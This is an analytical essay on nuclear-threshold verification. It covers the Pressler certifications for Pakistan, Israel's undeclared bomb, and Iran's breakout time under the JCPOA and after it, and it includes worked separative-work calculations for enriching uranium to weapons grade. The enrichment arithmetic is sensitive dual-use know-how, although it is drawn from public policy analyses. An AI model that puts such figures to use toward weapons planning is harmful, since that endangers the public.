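Reagan certified again in October 1986, just after the two years in that estimate had run out. That May, Representative Stephen Solarz had gone to Pakistan and, relying on American intelligence, told its ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, that the enrichment plant at Kahuta was making weapons-grade uranium. The Pakistanis denied it and refused any independent check. Soon after the certification, American newspapers carried intelligence reports of dramatic progress towards a weapon.

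Reagan's certificate, the *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1986), does not show what he thought "possess" meant. It repeats the words of the statute in one sentence and orders their publication in another.

In July 1987, customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium and a special steel used in centrifuges. In August, Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium to more than 90 per cent, although Zia had accepted a ceiling of 5 per cent. Zia laughed this off and said the United States would have to take his word.

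Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan to certify. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and wanted to punish Pakistan, advised him to wait. According to the National Security Archive, Adelman wanted to withhold the certificate to press Pakistan to stop enriching and smuggling. He doesn't seem to have argued that the certificate would be false. This suggests even the programme's sternest critic in the administration had no proof of a complete device, though the Archive had not obtained every paper on the case. Reagan (1987) certified on 17 December, the day a jury convicted Pervez.

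Reagan (1988) used the same wording again in November 1988. Much less is public about what the agencies knew by then. At the end of 1987, ACDA was still urging the administration to restore its "red lines" against several steps, including assembling a device, which implies that its officials thought assembly was still worth trying to prevent.

In 1989 Bush also certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. That November Glenn (1989), in *Nuclear Arms Race in South Asia*, told the Senate that Pakistan had violated its 5 per cent pledge, and put into the record a newspaper report that Washington had released it from the pledge. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shahryar Khan, said in February 1992 that "there was a capability" to build a bomb in 1989, and that his government had frozen the programme instead of going further. His statement and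 Bush's certificate can both be true, because the law required Bush to certify only that Pakistan had no device, not that it was unable to build one.

In October 1990 Bush concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times. He did not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and Pakistan did not receive 28 F-16s it had ordered. It still had not received them in 1995, when Pressler was still defending the refusal in the U.S. Senate.

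Many Pakistanis believe that the evidence had not changed and that Washington had merely stopped needing Pakistan after Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Bush certified once more after the withdrawal, so the timing fits only loosely. Both the withdrawal and a change in Pakistan's program may have mattered. Levite and Dalton write that Pakistan "purportedly" began to manufacture weapons in the early 1990s and kept the cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart. The declassified papers are mostly from 1984 to 1987 and don't show what the agencies told Bush.

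### Whether parts kept apart are a device

The amendment didn't define "possess", and American nonproliferation law had used the terms "manufacturing" and "acquiring" a device but never "possessing" one. It was therefore unclear whether a state possessed a device if it had made every component of a bomb but stored them in different buildings, so that it could truthfully say it had no assembled weapon.

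Legal advisers at the State Department wrote a report on the question, which Dawn summarises. It was not the department's official view. The advisers concluded that a state with all the necessary components possessed a device, even if it kept them disassembled in different places. But a state that lacked any essential element did not possess a device, whether it was unable to make that element or had decided not to.

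So the lawyers were strict about storage and lenient about the last missing part. The table applies their reading, the narrowest possible one and the text that Cranston and Glenn had wanted to four situations:

| Situation | Only an assembled device counts | State Department lawyers | Cranston and Glenn's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium and a design, but no finished parts | Aid continues | Aid continues | Aid stops |
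| Every part but one, left unmade on purpose | Aid continues | Aid continues | Aid stops |
| Every part, kept in separate places | Aid continues | Aid stops | Aid stops |
| An assembled device | Aid stops | Aid stops | Aid stops |

Glenn held the broadest view throughout. In November 1984 he told the head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission that Pakistan was doing what Israel had done, developing weapons and "stopping short of testing". Adelman, whose position was close to Glenn's, told Reagan that making highly enriched uranium was "no different" in kind from the other steps that would end American aid, and that a vague warning would lead Zia to think he could in effect stockpile weapons and keep the money. Both men wanted the limit set at a much earlier stage of weapons development, and neither was interpreting the word "possess" here.

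The narrowest reading is harder to attribute to anyone. Reagan came nearest to it in 1982, when he warned Zia that aid would end if Pakistan took specific steps, such as assembling or testing a device. In a 1984 letter, he wrote that enrichment above 5 per cent "would have the same significance" as those steps. But the letter contained no explicit threat, and aid continued when Pakistan enriched uranium past 90 per cent.

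The lawyers' reading of the statute is the most sensible of the three. Levite and Dalton reach a similar conclusion on technical grounds, judging that a state which has made its cores and components has "arguably" passed the threshold, even if it has not assembled them. But under this reading, a state that could make the missing part next week gets the same answer as one that has no idea how to make it (second row of the table). Whether one small component exists is also about the hardest thing for a foreign intelligence agency to find out. The lawyers themselves warned of "grey areas" over when a government had decided to stop short.

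### What a "yes" would have cost

In September 1985, CIA analysts expected that if Washington cut off aid over the bomb, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up the nuclear work. They thought he might even fall from power. In January 1988 Reagan released $480 million, the first part of a six-year package worth $4.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Agrees to Continued Aid to Pakistan*.

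The Pervez case shows how this affected the standard of proof. Around 26 July 1987 the State Department prepared to tell Congress that it would assume nothing until it had reviewed the evidence, and to warn against a hasty reaction while talks on Afghanistan were at a critical stage. Two days later it drafted a telegram to its embassies describing the steel as "probably intended" for Pakistan's centrifuges. Confidence was useful in the telegram, which was meant to get other governments to tighten their export controls, but could have stopped the aid if expressed to Congress. Adelman complained that the department's lawyers might "lawyer their way around" the Solarz Amendment.

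The Solarz Amendment had a waiver, so in January 1988 the White House could accept that Pakistan had broken the rule and still continue aid on grounds of national security. The Pressler Amendment had no waiver. To continue aid under it, a president had to state that Pakistan possessed no device. This was probably the amendment's worst feature, because a president who thought Pakistan might have a device, but needed its help anyway, had no honest way to continue the aid. An AI developer is in a similar position when it must judge its own model and has something to lose from one of the two answers.

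None of this shows that the certificates were false. Until at least 1987, the first finding was defensible on the lawyers' reading if Pakistan lacked some essential part. The second finding, that aid was significantly reducing the risk, is more doubtful because Pakistan was breaking its enrichment pledge while receiving the aid.

### The case for certifying

Reagan defended that second finding to Congress in December 1987, saying that aid was "the most effective means for dissuading Pakistan from acquiring nuclear explosive devices". In a January 1988 statement, the White House conceded "problem areas" but said that Pakistan still honoured "crucial nonproliferation criteria" (Reagan Library, 1988). It argued that cutting off aid would damage American strategy and was unlikely to stop the programme. The CIA's forecast supports this, and the Lahore historian adds that a president could only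 give his best judgement, since intelligence on a secret programme would always be incomplete.

The years after 1990 are a partial test of the argument, and they don't vindicate either side. Khan said in 1992 that the freeze was partly an effort to win back American aid, so losing the aid apparently influenced Pakistan's policy. But he also said Pakistan would not reverse its capability unless India did the same. If Levite and Dalton are right about production in the early 1990s, the freeze covered less than he implied. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

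### Israel and the last wires

The United States had already faced a similar problem with Israel. In January 1968 the State Department's official view was that Israel had "not embarked on a program to produce a nuclear weapon", according to *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006), by the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr. That November Paul Warnke of the Pentagon was negotiating the sale of Phantom aircraft with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the region, and Warnke wanted to know what the word meant. Rabin said a weapon had to be tested and publicly declared to count as introduced. Warnke concluded that Israel already had the bomb (Cohen and Burr 2006).

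American intelligence judged that Israel could assemble weapons by connecting the "last wires". Leaks in 1970 described components ready for quick assembly, though Levite and Dalton note that the leaks gave no technical detail. Israel would have had a device under the State Department lawyers' later reading of "possess", but it had kept its promise under Rabin's reading of "introduce".

Some American officials wanted to press Israel over its nuclear weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard warned in 1969 that failing to use American leverage would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel", according to the National Security Archive. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought public knowledge of the weapons was almost as dangerous as the weapons themselves, according to The Washington Times (2009). Nixon chose not to confront Israel and decided he could accept an unannounced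 bomb. Israel has neither confirmed nor denied its arsenal since.

### Stopping one step short

Israel and Pakistan each faced a test that depended on a single word, and each knew roughly what that word ruled out. A yes-or-no test like this has some value because it gives a state a reason not to take the last step toward a weapon. But it gives no reason to hold back on the earlier steps, and a state that has completed those can take the last one quickly.

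The test was also a poor way to follow the programme's progress. In 1984 the best American estimate was that Pakistan was at least two years from having enough fissile material. By the summer of 1987 it had enriched uranium past 90 per cent. Reagan certified the same finding in the same words in 1986, 1987 and 1988, so a member of Congress who read only the certificates would have learned of no progress until the finding changed in 1990.

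## Iran, 2013–2018: how a one-year breakout time was calculated

The six powers that negotiated with Iran from 2013 to 2015 relied on breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The law on Pakistan had instead depended on whether a state possessed a device. In April 2015 the White House put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the deal then being negotiated would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. Iran and the six powers concluded that deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in July.

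The one-year breakout time came from a standard formula. The arithmetic is not hard to repeat, but the result depends heavily on the analyst's inputs.

### Why the negotiators counted in months

President George W. Bush's administration had held that Iran should not operate even one centrifuge. By 2014 Iran had installed about 19,000 (Glaser, Mian and colleagues, *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*, 2014) and would not give up enrichment. The negotiators therefore had to decide how much enrichment they could accept.

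Iran's civilian needs did not provide a useful limit on its enrichment capacity. Iran wanted to be able to fuel its power reactor at Bushehr, which would take about 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. An SWU measures the effort needed to enrich uranium, and the uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000. A plant large enough to fuel Bushehr could therefore make material for about twenty bombs a year.

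Breakout time combined centrifuges, stocks and enrichment levels into one measure, so negotiators could accept more of one in return for less of another. It also estimated how long governments would have to intervene. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives this as the measure's main attraction for policymakers. In mid-2014 the negotiators still seemed to be discussing breakout times anywhere from six to twelve months.

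### What the deal limited

An interim agreement in November 2013 had already stopped Iran from enriching to 20 per cent. The JCPOA's main limits are in EEAS's *Annex I*, the technical annex as published by the European Union's diplomatic service:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent U-235 | 15 years |
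| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67 per cent, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Fordow, a second, underground plant | No uranium enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Reprocessing of spent fuel | None, except to make medical and industrial isotopes | 15 years |

The IR-1 is a poor centrifuge, descended from a Pakistani model that A. Q. Khan's network sold to Iran. Pakistan had dropped the design by the mid-1980s. Iran had to store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring but did not have to destroy them. It also had to get rid of nearly all of its low-enriched uranium, about 10,000 kg.

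The annex gives the stock as a weight of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Fluorine makes up about a third of that weight, so 300 kg of the gas contains about 203 kg of uranium.

### The separative-work formula

Rob Goldston, writing for The Times of Israel, defines separative work as the number of centrifuges multiplied by how long they run and by the separative power of each. An analyst who knows how much work a bomb's worth of uranium requires can therefore divide by the capacity of the plant to get a time. The work required is

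SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

where

- P is the mass of enriched product in kilograms, and p the fraction of it that is U-235;
- W is the mass of the waste stream, called tails, and w its U-235 fraction;
- F is the mass of uranium fed in, and f its U-235 fraction;
- V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is any of these fractions and ln is the natural logarithm.

V is zero when the two isotopes are present in equal amounts and rises as the mixture becomes richer in either one. Total uranium is conserved, so F = P + W. U-235 is conserved too, and combining the two conditions gives F = P(p − w)/(f − w).

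Take one significant quantity at 90 per cent enrichment, which is 27.8 kg of uranium. Natural uranium is 0.711 per cent U-235. If the waste still holds 0.4 per cent, Iran would have to feed in 8,003 kg of natural uranium and would discard 7,975 kg. V comes to 1.758 for the product, 5.473 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is

27.8 × 1.758 + 7,975 × 5.473 − 8,003 × 4.869 ≈ 4,700 SWU

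(with unrounded values, 4,734). That is 170.4 SWU per kilogram of product, which matches the 170.42 in a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin that the Washington Institute published.

If Iran reduced the U-235 content of the waste to 0.3 per cent, it would need less natural uranium but more enrichment work, about 5,400 SWU. An operator in a hurry with plenty of natural uranium would accept the richer waste.

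Suppose each IR-1 does 0.9 SWU a year. The permitted 5,060 machines would then do 4,554 SWU a year between them:

| | Waste at 0.4% | Waste at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium needed | 8,003 kg | 6,062 kg |
| Work for one significant quantity | 4,734 SWU | 5,359 SWU |
| Time, from natural uranium only | 12.5 months | 14.1 months |
| Time, using the 300 kg stock first | 10.4 months | 11.6 months |

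The last row matters because Iran would also start from its stock of low-enriched uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* also assumes that Iran would use up this stock first. Enriching uranium from 3.67 to 90 per cent takes only 63.29 SWU per kilogram of product, according to Garwin's spreadsheet. The permitted stock would yield about 7.4 kg of weapons-grade uranium, roughly a quarter of what one bomb needs, and would save 793 SWU, or two months. An analyst who mistook the 300 kg of gas for 300 kg of uranium would subtract three months instead of two.

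The figure of 63.29 also explains why the uranium stock mattered as much as the centrifuges. Nearly two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 3.67 per cent. At 19.75 per cent, about nine-tenths is done and only 17.70 SWU per kilogram remain. The 60 per cent uranium that Iran held by 2025 was closer still to weapons grade. Before the deal, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for several bombs, so it could have skipped the slow early work and, even with such weak centrifuges, produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months.

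Both results in the last row are a little under a year. The formula assumes an ideal plant that loses nothing, but the official estimate didn't. According to *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the agreement, that estimate used the IR-1's observed performance and the existing arrangement of the machines at Natanz, which was poorly suited to making weapons-grade material. American officials had some basis for these adjustments. The Energy Department's laboratories evaluated technical proposals throughout the talks, according to a statement that The Iran Primer reproduces, and the New York Times reported in 2015 that the United States ran its own IR-1s to test its assumptions.

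### How the same data gave different answers

Every input is open to some argument. The next table starts from the 10.4-month result and changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 10.4 months |
| The bomb takes 25 kg of 90% uranium, not 27.8 kg | 9.1 months |
| It takes 20 kg | 6.9 months |
| Each IR-1 does 1 SWU a year | 9.3 months |
| Each IR-1 does 0.75 SWU a year | 12.5 months |
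| The waste holds 0.3% U-235 | 11.6 months |
| Iran needs two months to prepare the plant | 12.4 months |
| Iran brings 164 stored IR-1s back into use every month | About 9 months |

None of these assumptions is unusual, but their effects add up. Just confusing 25 kg of U-235 with 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, a common mistake, shortens the estimate by more than a month. Using the same treaty text and inspection reports, an analyst who assumes 20 kg and 1 SWU per machine gets just over six months, while one who assumes 0.75 SWU, 0.3 per cent waste and a two-month start gets sixteen months.

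Breakout would take longer if Iran had to shut down its centrifuges and reconnect them for higher enrichment, but it could take less time if Iran reinstalled the machines it had in storage. *Coming Up Short*, a Substack essay by strategicsimplicity, works through a case in which Iran installs about a thousand new centrifuges a month, each doing 6 SWU a year. The new machines soon outproduce the original 5,000, and breakout takes four to five months.

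Before the deal, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated that it would leave Iran with a breakout time of less than a year. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, he calculated nine months from natural uranium, or seven to eight if Iran kept 500 kg of low-enriched gas. He assumed 5,000 SWU of work, 1 SWU per centrifuge a year, and 6,500 centrifuges, the number in press reports of the talks. With the 5,060 centrifuges the deal finally allowed, his method gives almost twelve months from natural uranium, so much of the disagreement came from his assumption about the deal's terms.

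Estimates of the breakout time before the deal are harder to reconcile. For the roughly 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges that Iran was running, the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives 1.6 months, and Heinonen gives three. Glaser and colleagues give three to four months for about 10,000 machines. The official estimate was two to three months, which *Uranium* explains as the time with every installed centrifuge running, about twice as many as were in operation.

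In March 2009 estimates based on a single IAEA report had differed even more widely. The report showed that Iran had 1,010 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to about 3.5 per cent. When an interviewer asked Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether Iran had enough for a bomb, he said "We think they do." Kemp and Glaser (2009) replied in *Statement on Iran's ability to make a nuclear weapon* that Iran would need roughly a year to produce the material, and more realistically three. Sixteen days later *Nuclear Weapon Breakout Scenarios* (Albright, Brannan and Shire, 2009) estimated the time at under six months.

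Kemp and Glaser had counted 4,000 centrifuges and estimated their output from a recent 74-day period. Albright and colleagues counted almost 6,000, assumed that each could produce 1.5 to 2 SWU a year, and objected that Kemp and Glaser had left out secret plants. The output they assumed was too high, or at least premature, since several more years of operation showed the IR-1 producing only 0.7 to 1 SWU a year. Their objection about secret plants turned out to be stronger.

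A range conveys the uncertainty better than a single figure in these conditions. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) estimated a breakout time of 3.8 months for February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months. But such a range covers only uncertainty in the inputs that the analysts chose to vary.

### One bomb's worth of material

Many critics accepted the arithmetic but objected that it covered material for only one bomb, which is not an arsenal. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) points out that Iran had never tested a device, so it would need at least two bombs' worth of material to test one and keep one. A critic of the talks writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought that even three would be a gamble. Under the JCPOA's limits, and on the assumptions behind the 10.4-month figure,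 two significant quantities would take nearly 23 months, more than twice as long as one, because the first would use up the low-enriched stock.

This is a good objection to breakout time as a forecast, since Iran would have been foolish to risk war for one untested bomb. It is weaker against breakout time as a safety margin, because foreign governments could not be sure that Iran would wait until it could build a second. The FPRI critic also accepts that rushing to build the first would be a proliferation threat.

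Breakout time also leaves out weaponisation, for which estimates ran from several months to about two years. Officials and journalists regularly forgot this and described Iran as weeks from a bomb. The Arms Control Association warns that this confusion can make a military strike look more urgent than it is. One argument for the measure is that enrichment is the last stage outsiders can follow with any precision. The negotiators also restricted later work. EEAS's *Annex I* bans Iran from working with uranium metal for 15 years and from using computer models of nuclear explosive devices indefinitely, but these bans do not affect the twelve-month figure.

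Critics also object that every country has a breakout time, including those that nobody suspects, and that the figure measures capacity rather than intent. Crisis Group notes that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years before the deal, and Iran had not rushed to build a bomb. This is a strong argument against ranking countries by breakout time or treating a short one as proof of a plan. The negotiators, who already distrusted Iran, used the number more narrowly, to compare its programme before and after a set of restrictions.

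### Fordow and the secret route

The formula's most serious gap is that it covers only centrifuges that somebody has counted. A state could "sneak out" by enriching uranium at a plant it had never declared. According to Heinonen, Iran could do this either by building a whole secret chain, from the mine to the enrichment plant, or by diverting low-enriched uranium from Natanz to a small hidden site and finishing the enrichment there. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* reports that American intelligence agencies thought a secret plant was the more likely route.

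Iran had already built a secret enrichment plant at Fordow, deep underground, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. The plant became public in September 2009, six months after Albright and colleagues had criticised Kemp and Glaser for assuming that no such site existed.

Fordow also shows that analysts can know the number of centrifuges and still disagree widely about breakout time. FPRI reports that Albright expected a full set of 3,000 IR-1s there to take about a year to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb, while Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka of the Federation of American Scientists said four years. If both estimates used the 4,734 SWU calculated above, Albright assumed about 1.6 SWU per machine per year, and Oelrich and Barzashka assumed about 0.4.

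A longer breakout time may not have worried Iran much. The FPRI critic argues that foreign aircraft could wreck Natanz as soon as a breakout became obvious, so Iran would do better to enrich at Fordow, inside a mountain, where the centrifuges might survive an attack. On this view, the important period is the time Iran needs to move machines and equipment back into Fordow, when the operation is still vulnerable. Nobody could calculate that time from separative work, and moving equipment might not seem a good enough reason for war.

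The JCPOA dealt with secret plants by inspection. Iran agreed to let the IAEA monitor all its uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its stock of the main rotating centrifuge parts for 20. A hidden plant would therefore need uranium and centrifuges from outside the monitored supply. At Fordow, where Iran could keep up to 1,044 centrifuges but not enrich uranium, inspectors could ask for access every day. If they asked to visit a suspected undeclared site elsewhere, the annex allowed 14 days to settle the request, seven more for a joint commission to advise by majority vote, and three for Iran to comply, for a total of 24 days.

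Measures like these reduce the chance of a secret plant, but nobody can express their effect in months of breakout time. Even estimates for a hypothetical secret plant leave out the time needed to build it. Iran Watch, for example, calculates only how fast a finished plant with 3,132 centrifuges could enrich uranium. The public debate therefore concentrated on the declared plant at Natanz, for which a breakout time could be calculated, although the intelligence agencies thought Iran was less likely to make a bomb there than at a secret plant.

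### Obama's red line and Netanyahu's

Before the talks, the United States and Israel had disagreed about when to use force. President Barack Obama said in 2012 that he would not accept Iran "having a nuclear weapon". Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran earlier, at a "nuclear weapons capability". Israeli officials indicated that this meant 240 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, from which Iran could have made a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in one or two months.

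Hymans and Gratias (2013) argue in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* that the two positions depend on different guesses about testing. If Iran would test a device before deploying any weapons, other countries would know when it had crossed Obama's line, and would probably see the preparations. If it would build bombs in secret without a test, as Israel did, other countries could reliably track its stock of material but not the later steps. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, described the difficulty with Obama's line: "how do you tell that they have not assembled?"

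They side with Obama, for much the same reasons that Hymans gave in 2010, and add two arguments about Iran in particular. One is that Israel's silence about its bomb depended on unusual conditions. Israelis were uneasy about the bomb and content not to discuss it, the state was strong enough to keep the secret, and the United States went along with it. Israel had no nuclear-armed neighbour to deter, and its scientists had allegedly seen data from French tests. Iran, by contrast, had feuding factions, a hostile United States, nuclear-armed rivals and a weaker technical record.

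The other argument is based on missile tests. Hymans and Gratias collected data on 35 Iranian flight tests of medium-range missiles and space rockets between 1998 and 2012. About half seem to have been meant to check that the equipment worked, and the rest to impress Iranians or foreign negotiators. Iran usually announced the successes. Israel, by contrast, deployed its first ballistic missiles almost twenty years before it tested one from its own territory. Hymans and Gratias argue that a government that behaves like Iran's would not trust a bomb it had never tested.

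The missile record is fair evidence that Iran's leaders like to see a weapon work before they rely on it, but weaker evidence that they would test a nuclear weapon. Hymans and Gratias show that sanctions and threats did not slow the missile tests, but a nuclear test could have brought an immediate attack, as Shire argued in her 2010 reply to Hymans. Hymans and Gratias's argument also helps to decide when to regard Iran as armed, which is not the question Netanyahu was asking. A government that wants to prevent Iran from becoming armed has to act earlier, and how much earlier depends on how long its response would take.

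### What the year was for

The JCPOA's negotiators started with a period long enough for other governments to notice a violation and act, then set limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium that would keep Iran at least that far from a bomb's worth of material. Although Obama's own red line was the finished weapon, the deal kept Iran a year from the material, compared with a month or two under Netanyahu's 240 kg limit. But Netanyahu's limit had no expiry date, while the deal's one-year breakout time was due to start shrinking after year 10. Some contributors to *Uranium* expected it to be back to two or three months by year 15, and others expected a few weeks.

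Heinonen treats the required breakout time as the sum of detection time and action time. If Iran broke the rules openly, the IAEA would know within two weeks at worst, and its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide the violation, inspectors would depend on environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months, and confirmation another month. He thought this would leave only three or four months for a response. A one-year breakout time would leave several months more.

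These figures give no particular reason to choose 12 months. FPRI quotes Gary Samore, who had worked on weapons of mass destruction in Obama's White House, as saying that the administration needed a year "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". Critics on opposite sides of the debate doubted that the extra time would be useful. Crisis Group, which favoured engagement with Iran, saw little practical difference between six, 12 and 24 months because the United States could launch air strikes within days. The FPRI critic, who thought the deal too weak, agreed that bombing would take no more than a few weeks, and he did not believe diplomats could talk Iran out of a breakout once it had begun.

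The case for a longer breakout time is that it allows responses other than bombing. Albright argued that with only weeks to spare, military force would be the only option left. A one-year breakout time was therefore worth having if sanctions or negotiations could persuade Iran to stop within a few months. Whether they could was a political judgement that could not be calculated with an enrichment formula.

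Events after 2018 tested this only in part, because Iran never made a dash for a bomb. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal that year while Iran was still complying, and in January 2019 his director of national intelligence still put breakout time at about a year. From May 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one by one, telling the IAEA beforehand each time. Heinonen had warned of this kind of gradual "creep-out". By June 2020 Iran had 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 per cent, over five times the permitted amount, and the Arms Control Association put the range of breakout estimates at three to six months. Detection took no time because Iran had announced each breach, but other governments did not bring Iran back within the limits despite more than a year's warning.

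## Iran, 2021–2026: a breakout time near zero and a stockpile nobody can verify

In January 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent at Fordow, and in April it began enriching to 60 per cent, according to the Wisconsin Project. By then it had also installed centrifuges several times as powerful as the old IR-1. Breakout time, which the 2015 deal had held at about a year, had already dropped to months. By the middle of 2022 some analysts put it at zero, and it was no longer very useful for tracking the programme. Since June 2025 outsiders have not known how much 60 per cent uranium Iran still has or where it is.

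### How breakout time reached zero

In mid-2022 Iran had 43.1 kg of 60 per cent enriched uranium, slightly more than one significant quantity (SQ), which is about 42 kg at that level. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, concluded that Iran could now be sure of having enough material for a nuclear explosive.

Albright and Burkhard reached a breakout time of zero partly by changing what they measured. Breakout time normally refers to weapons-grade uranium, and Iran had none. They thought Iran would need up to a few weeks to make some, using only a small part of its advanced centrifuges. They said zero because they considered the 60 per cent uranium usable in a bomb without further enrichment. The Wisconsin Project agrees that it is usable, in a heavier weapon, but doubts that Iran would build one when it could get to 90 per cent so quickly.

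The stock was also very close to one SQ. The IAEA describes the material as enriched "up to" 60 per cent, so the Wisconsin Project assumes an average of 54 per cent in its calculations. The 43.1 kg of uranium would contain 25.9 kg of U-235 at 60 per cent, slightly more than an SQ, but 23.3 kg at 54 per cent, slightly less. Within three years Iran had ten times as much uranium, which was well over one SQ at either enrichment level.

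Albright and Burkhard also estimated how soon Iran could have enough uranium for further weapons, which was more informative than the breakout time of zero. It could have enough for a second weapon within a month of starting a breakout, a third in six weeks, a fourth in under three months and a fifth in six months. They used these figures to argue against returning to the 2015 deal, because Iran had shown that it could quickly rebuild whatever it dismantled. But a supporter of a deal could use the same figures to argue that getting the uranium out of Iran was urgent.

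### The work left from 60 per cent

After the June 2025 strikes, Iran Watch, the Wisconsin Project's website, published estimates of the enrichment work needed to make five weapons from different starting materials. The table converts these figures to one weapon, and then to one SQ. The last column gives the time the work would take in Iran Watch's hypothetical secret plant with 3,132 advanced centrifuges.

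| Starting material | Work for one weapon (20 kg at 90%) | Work for one SQ (27.8 kg at 90%) | Time for one SQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at up to 60% | 112 SWU | 156 SWU | 4 days |
| Uranium at up to 5% | 1,197 SWU | 1,663 SWU | 6 weeks |
| Natural uranium | 3,893 SWU | 5,407 SWU | 4.5 months |

Iran Watch assumes that each weapon needs 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which contains 18 kg of U-235. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235, so Iran Watch's estimates of what a given number of weapons requires are 28 per cent lower than they would be using the IAEA's figure. This choice doesn't affect the comparison between the rows. Starting from uranium enriched to 60 per cent, Iran would have less than 3 per cent of the enrichment work left to do.

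Under the 2015 deal, assuming 20 kg for a bomb instead of 27.8 kg shortened the estimated breakout time by three and a half months. With 60 per cent uranium in this plant, the same change shortens it by about one day. Analysts no longer had much reason to argue about how many kilograms a bomb needs or the output of each centrifuge. The time Iran would take to prepare the equipment, which the formula leaves out, mattered more.

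But breakout time had also stopped reflecting real changes in the programme. Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium grew from 43 kg in mid-2022 to 441 kg in June 2025, yet breakout time by Albright and Burkhard's method was zero at both dates. Similarly, a benchmark stops distinguishing between AI models once they all score near the top.

Analysts therefore began estimating how many weapons Iran could enrich enough uranium for. On the eve of the strikes, the Wisconsin Project put this at five weapons in about a week and eight in less than two weeks. The count rose as the stockpile grew, but it revived the old argument about how many kilograms a weapon needs. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said that 440.9 kg of 60 per cent uranium could be enough for ten bombs. Iran Watch assumes less uranium per bomb, so it gets twelve from a slightly smaller stock of 408.6 kg.

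The 60 per cent uranium also makes a secret plant easier to hide. A site with 1,044 advanced centrifuges, which Iran Watch compares in size to two and a half basketball courts, would need more than four years to enrich enough uranium for five weapons if it started with natural uranium, but only about six weeks if it started at 60 per cent. Neither figure includes the time to build the plant.

Iran may already have centrifuges that inspectors don't know about. Since February 2021, the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make them. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran made 10 per cent more of its advanced centrifuges than it installed at declared sites, it would have over 1,300 extra. The calculation illustrates what inspectors could have missed, and there is no evidence that Iran made the extra centrifuges.

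### What the 2007 estimate counted as a weapons programme

Once Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb within days or weeks, how close it was to having one depended mainly on weaponisation, for which the evidence was much older and thinner. The Wisconsin Project's account of an IAEA investigation describes a coordinated weapons programme between 1999 and 2003 that aimed to build five warheads. Iran developed several components, ran computer models and tests with conventional explosives, and worked on fitting a nuclear payload to its Shahab-3 missile.

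In December 2007, American intelligence agencies published the main judgements of a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. They had high confidence that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program" in the autumn of 2003. A footnote defined the term as weapon design, weaponisation, and any secret work on converting or enriching uranium, excluding the conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian.

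According to Albright and Burkhard, Iran's biggest bottleneck in 2003 was weapons-grade uranium, which it would have taken at least a few more years to accumulate. If they are right, Iran kept working towards that uranium and stopped work that wasn't holding it up. It could therefore halt its weapons programme, as the agencies defined one, and still get steadily closer to a bomb.

The agencies left out declared enrichment because inspectors were watching it and it has civilian uses. Counting it would have meant treating any country's enrichment plant as a weapons programme. A secret enrichment plant such as Fordow did count under the same definition. But anyone who read the headline judgement without the footnote could easily have thought that Iran had given up its route to the bomb, when the agencies judged that it was at least keeping the option open.

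American intelligence and the IAEA still hold that Iran halted its effort to develop a warhead in 2003, but Israel and some independent experts say that it secretly continued important parts of the work. They rely partly on an archive of apparently official Iranian documents that Israeli intelligence obtained and revealed in 2018. According to the Wisconsin Project, these documents indicate that Iran divided the programme into open and covert activities and retained a team of experts.

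For years the American agencies had also told Congress that Iran was not undertaking the "key nuclear weapons-development activities necessary to produce a testable nuclear device". They dropped that sentence in mid-2024. They may have seen new work, or they may only have become less sure that there was none.

### Why weaponisation estimates ran from months to years

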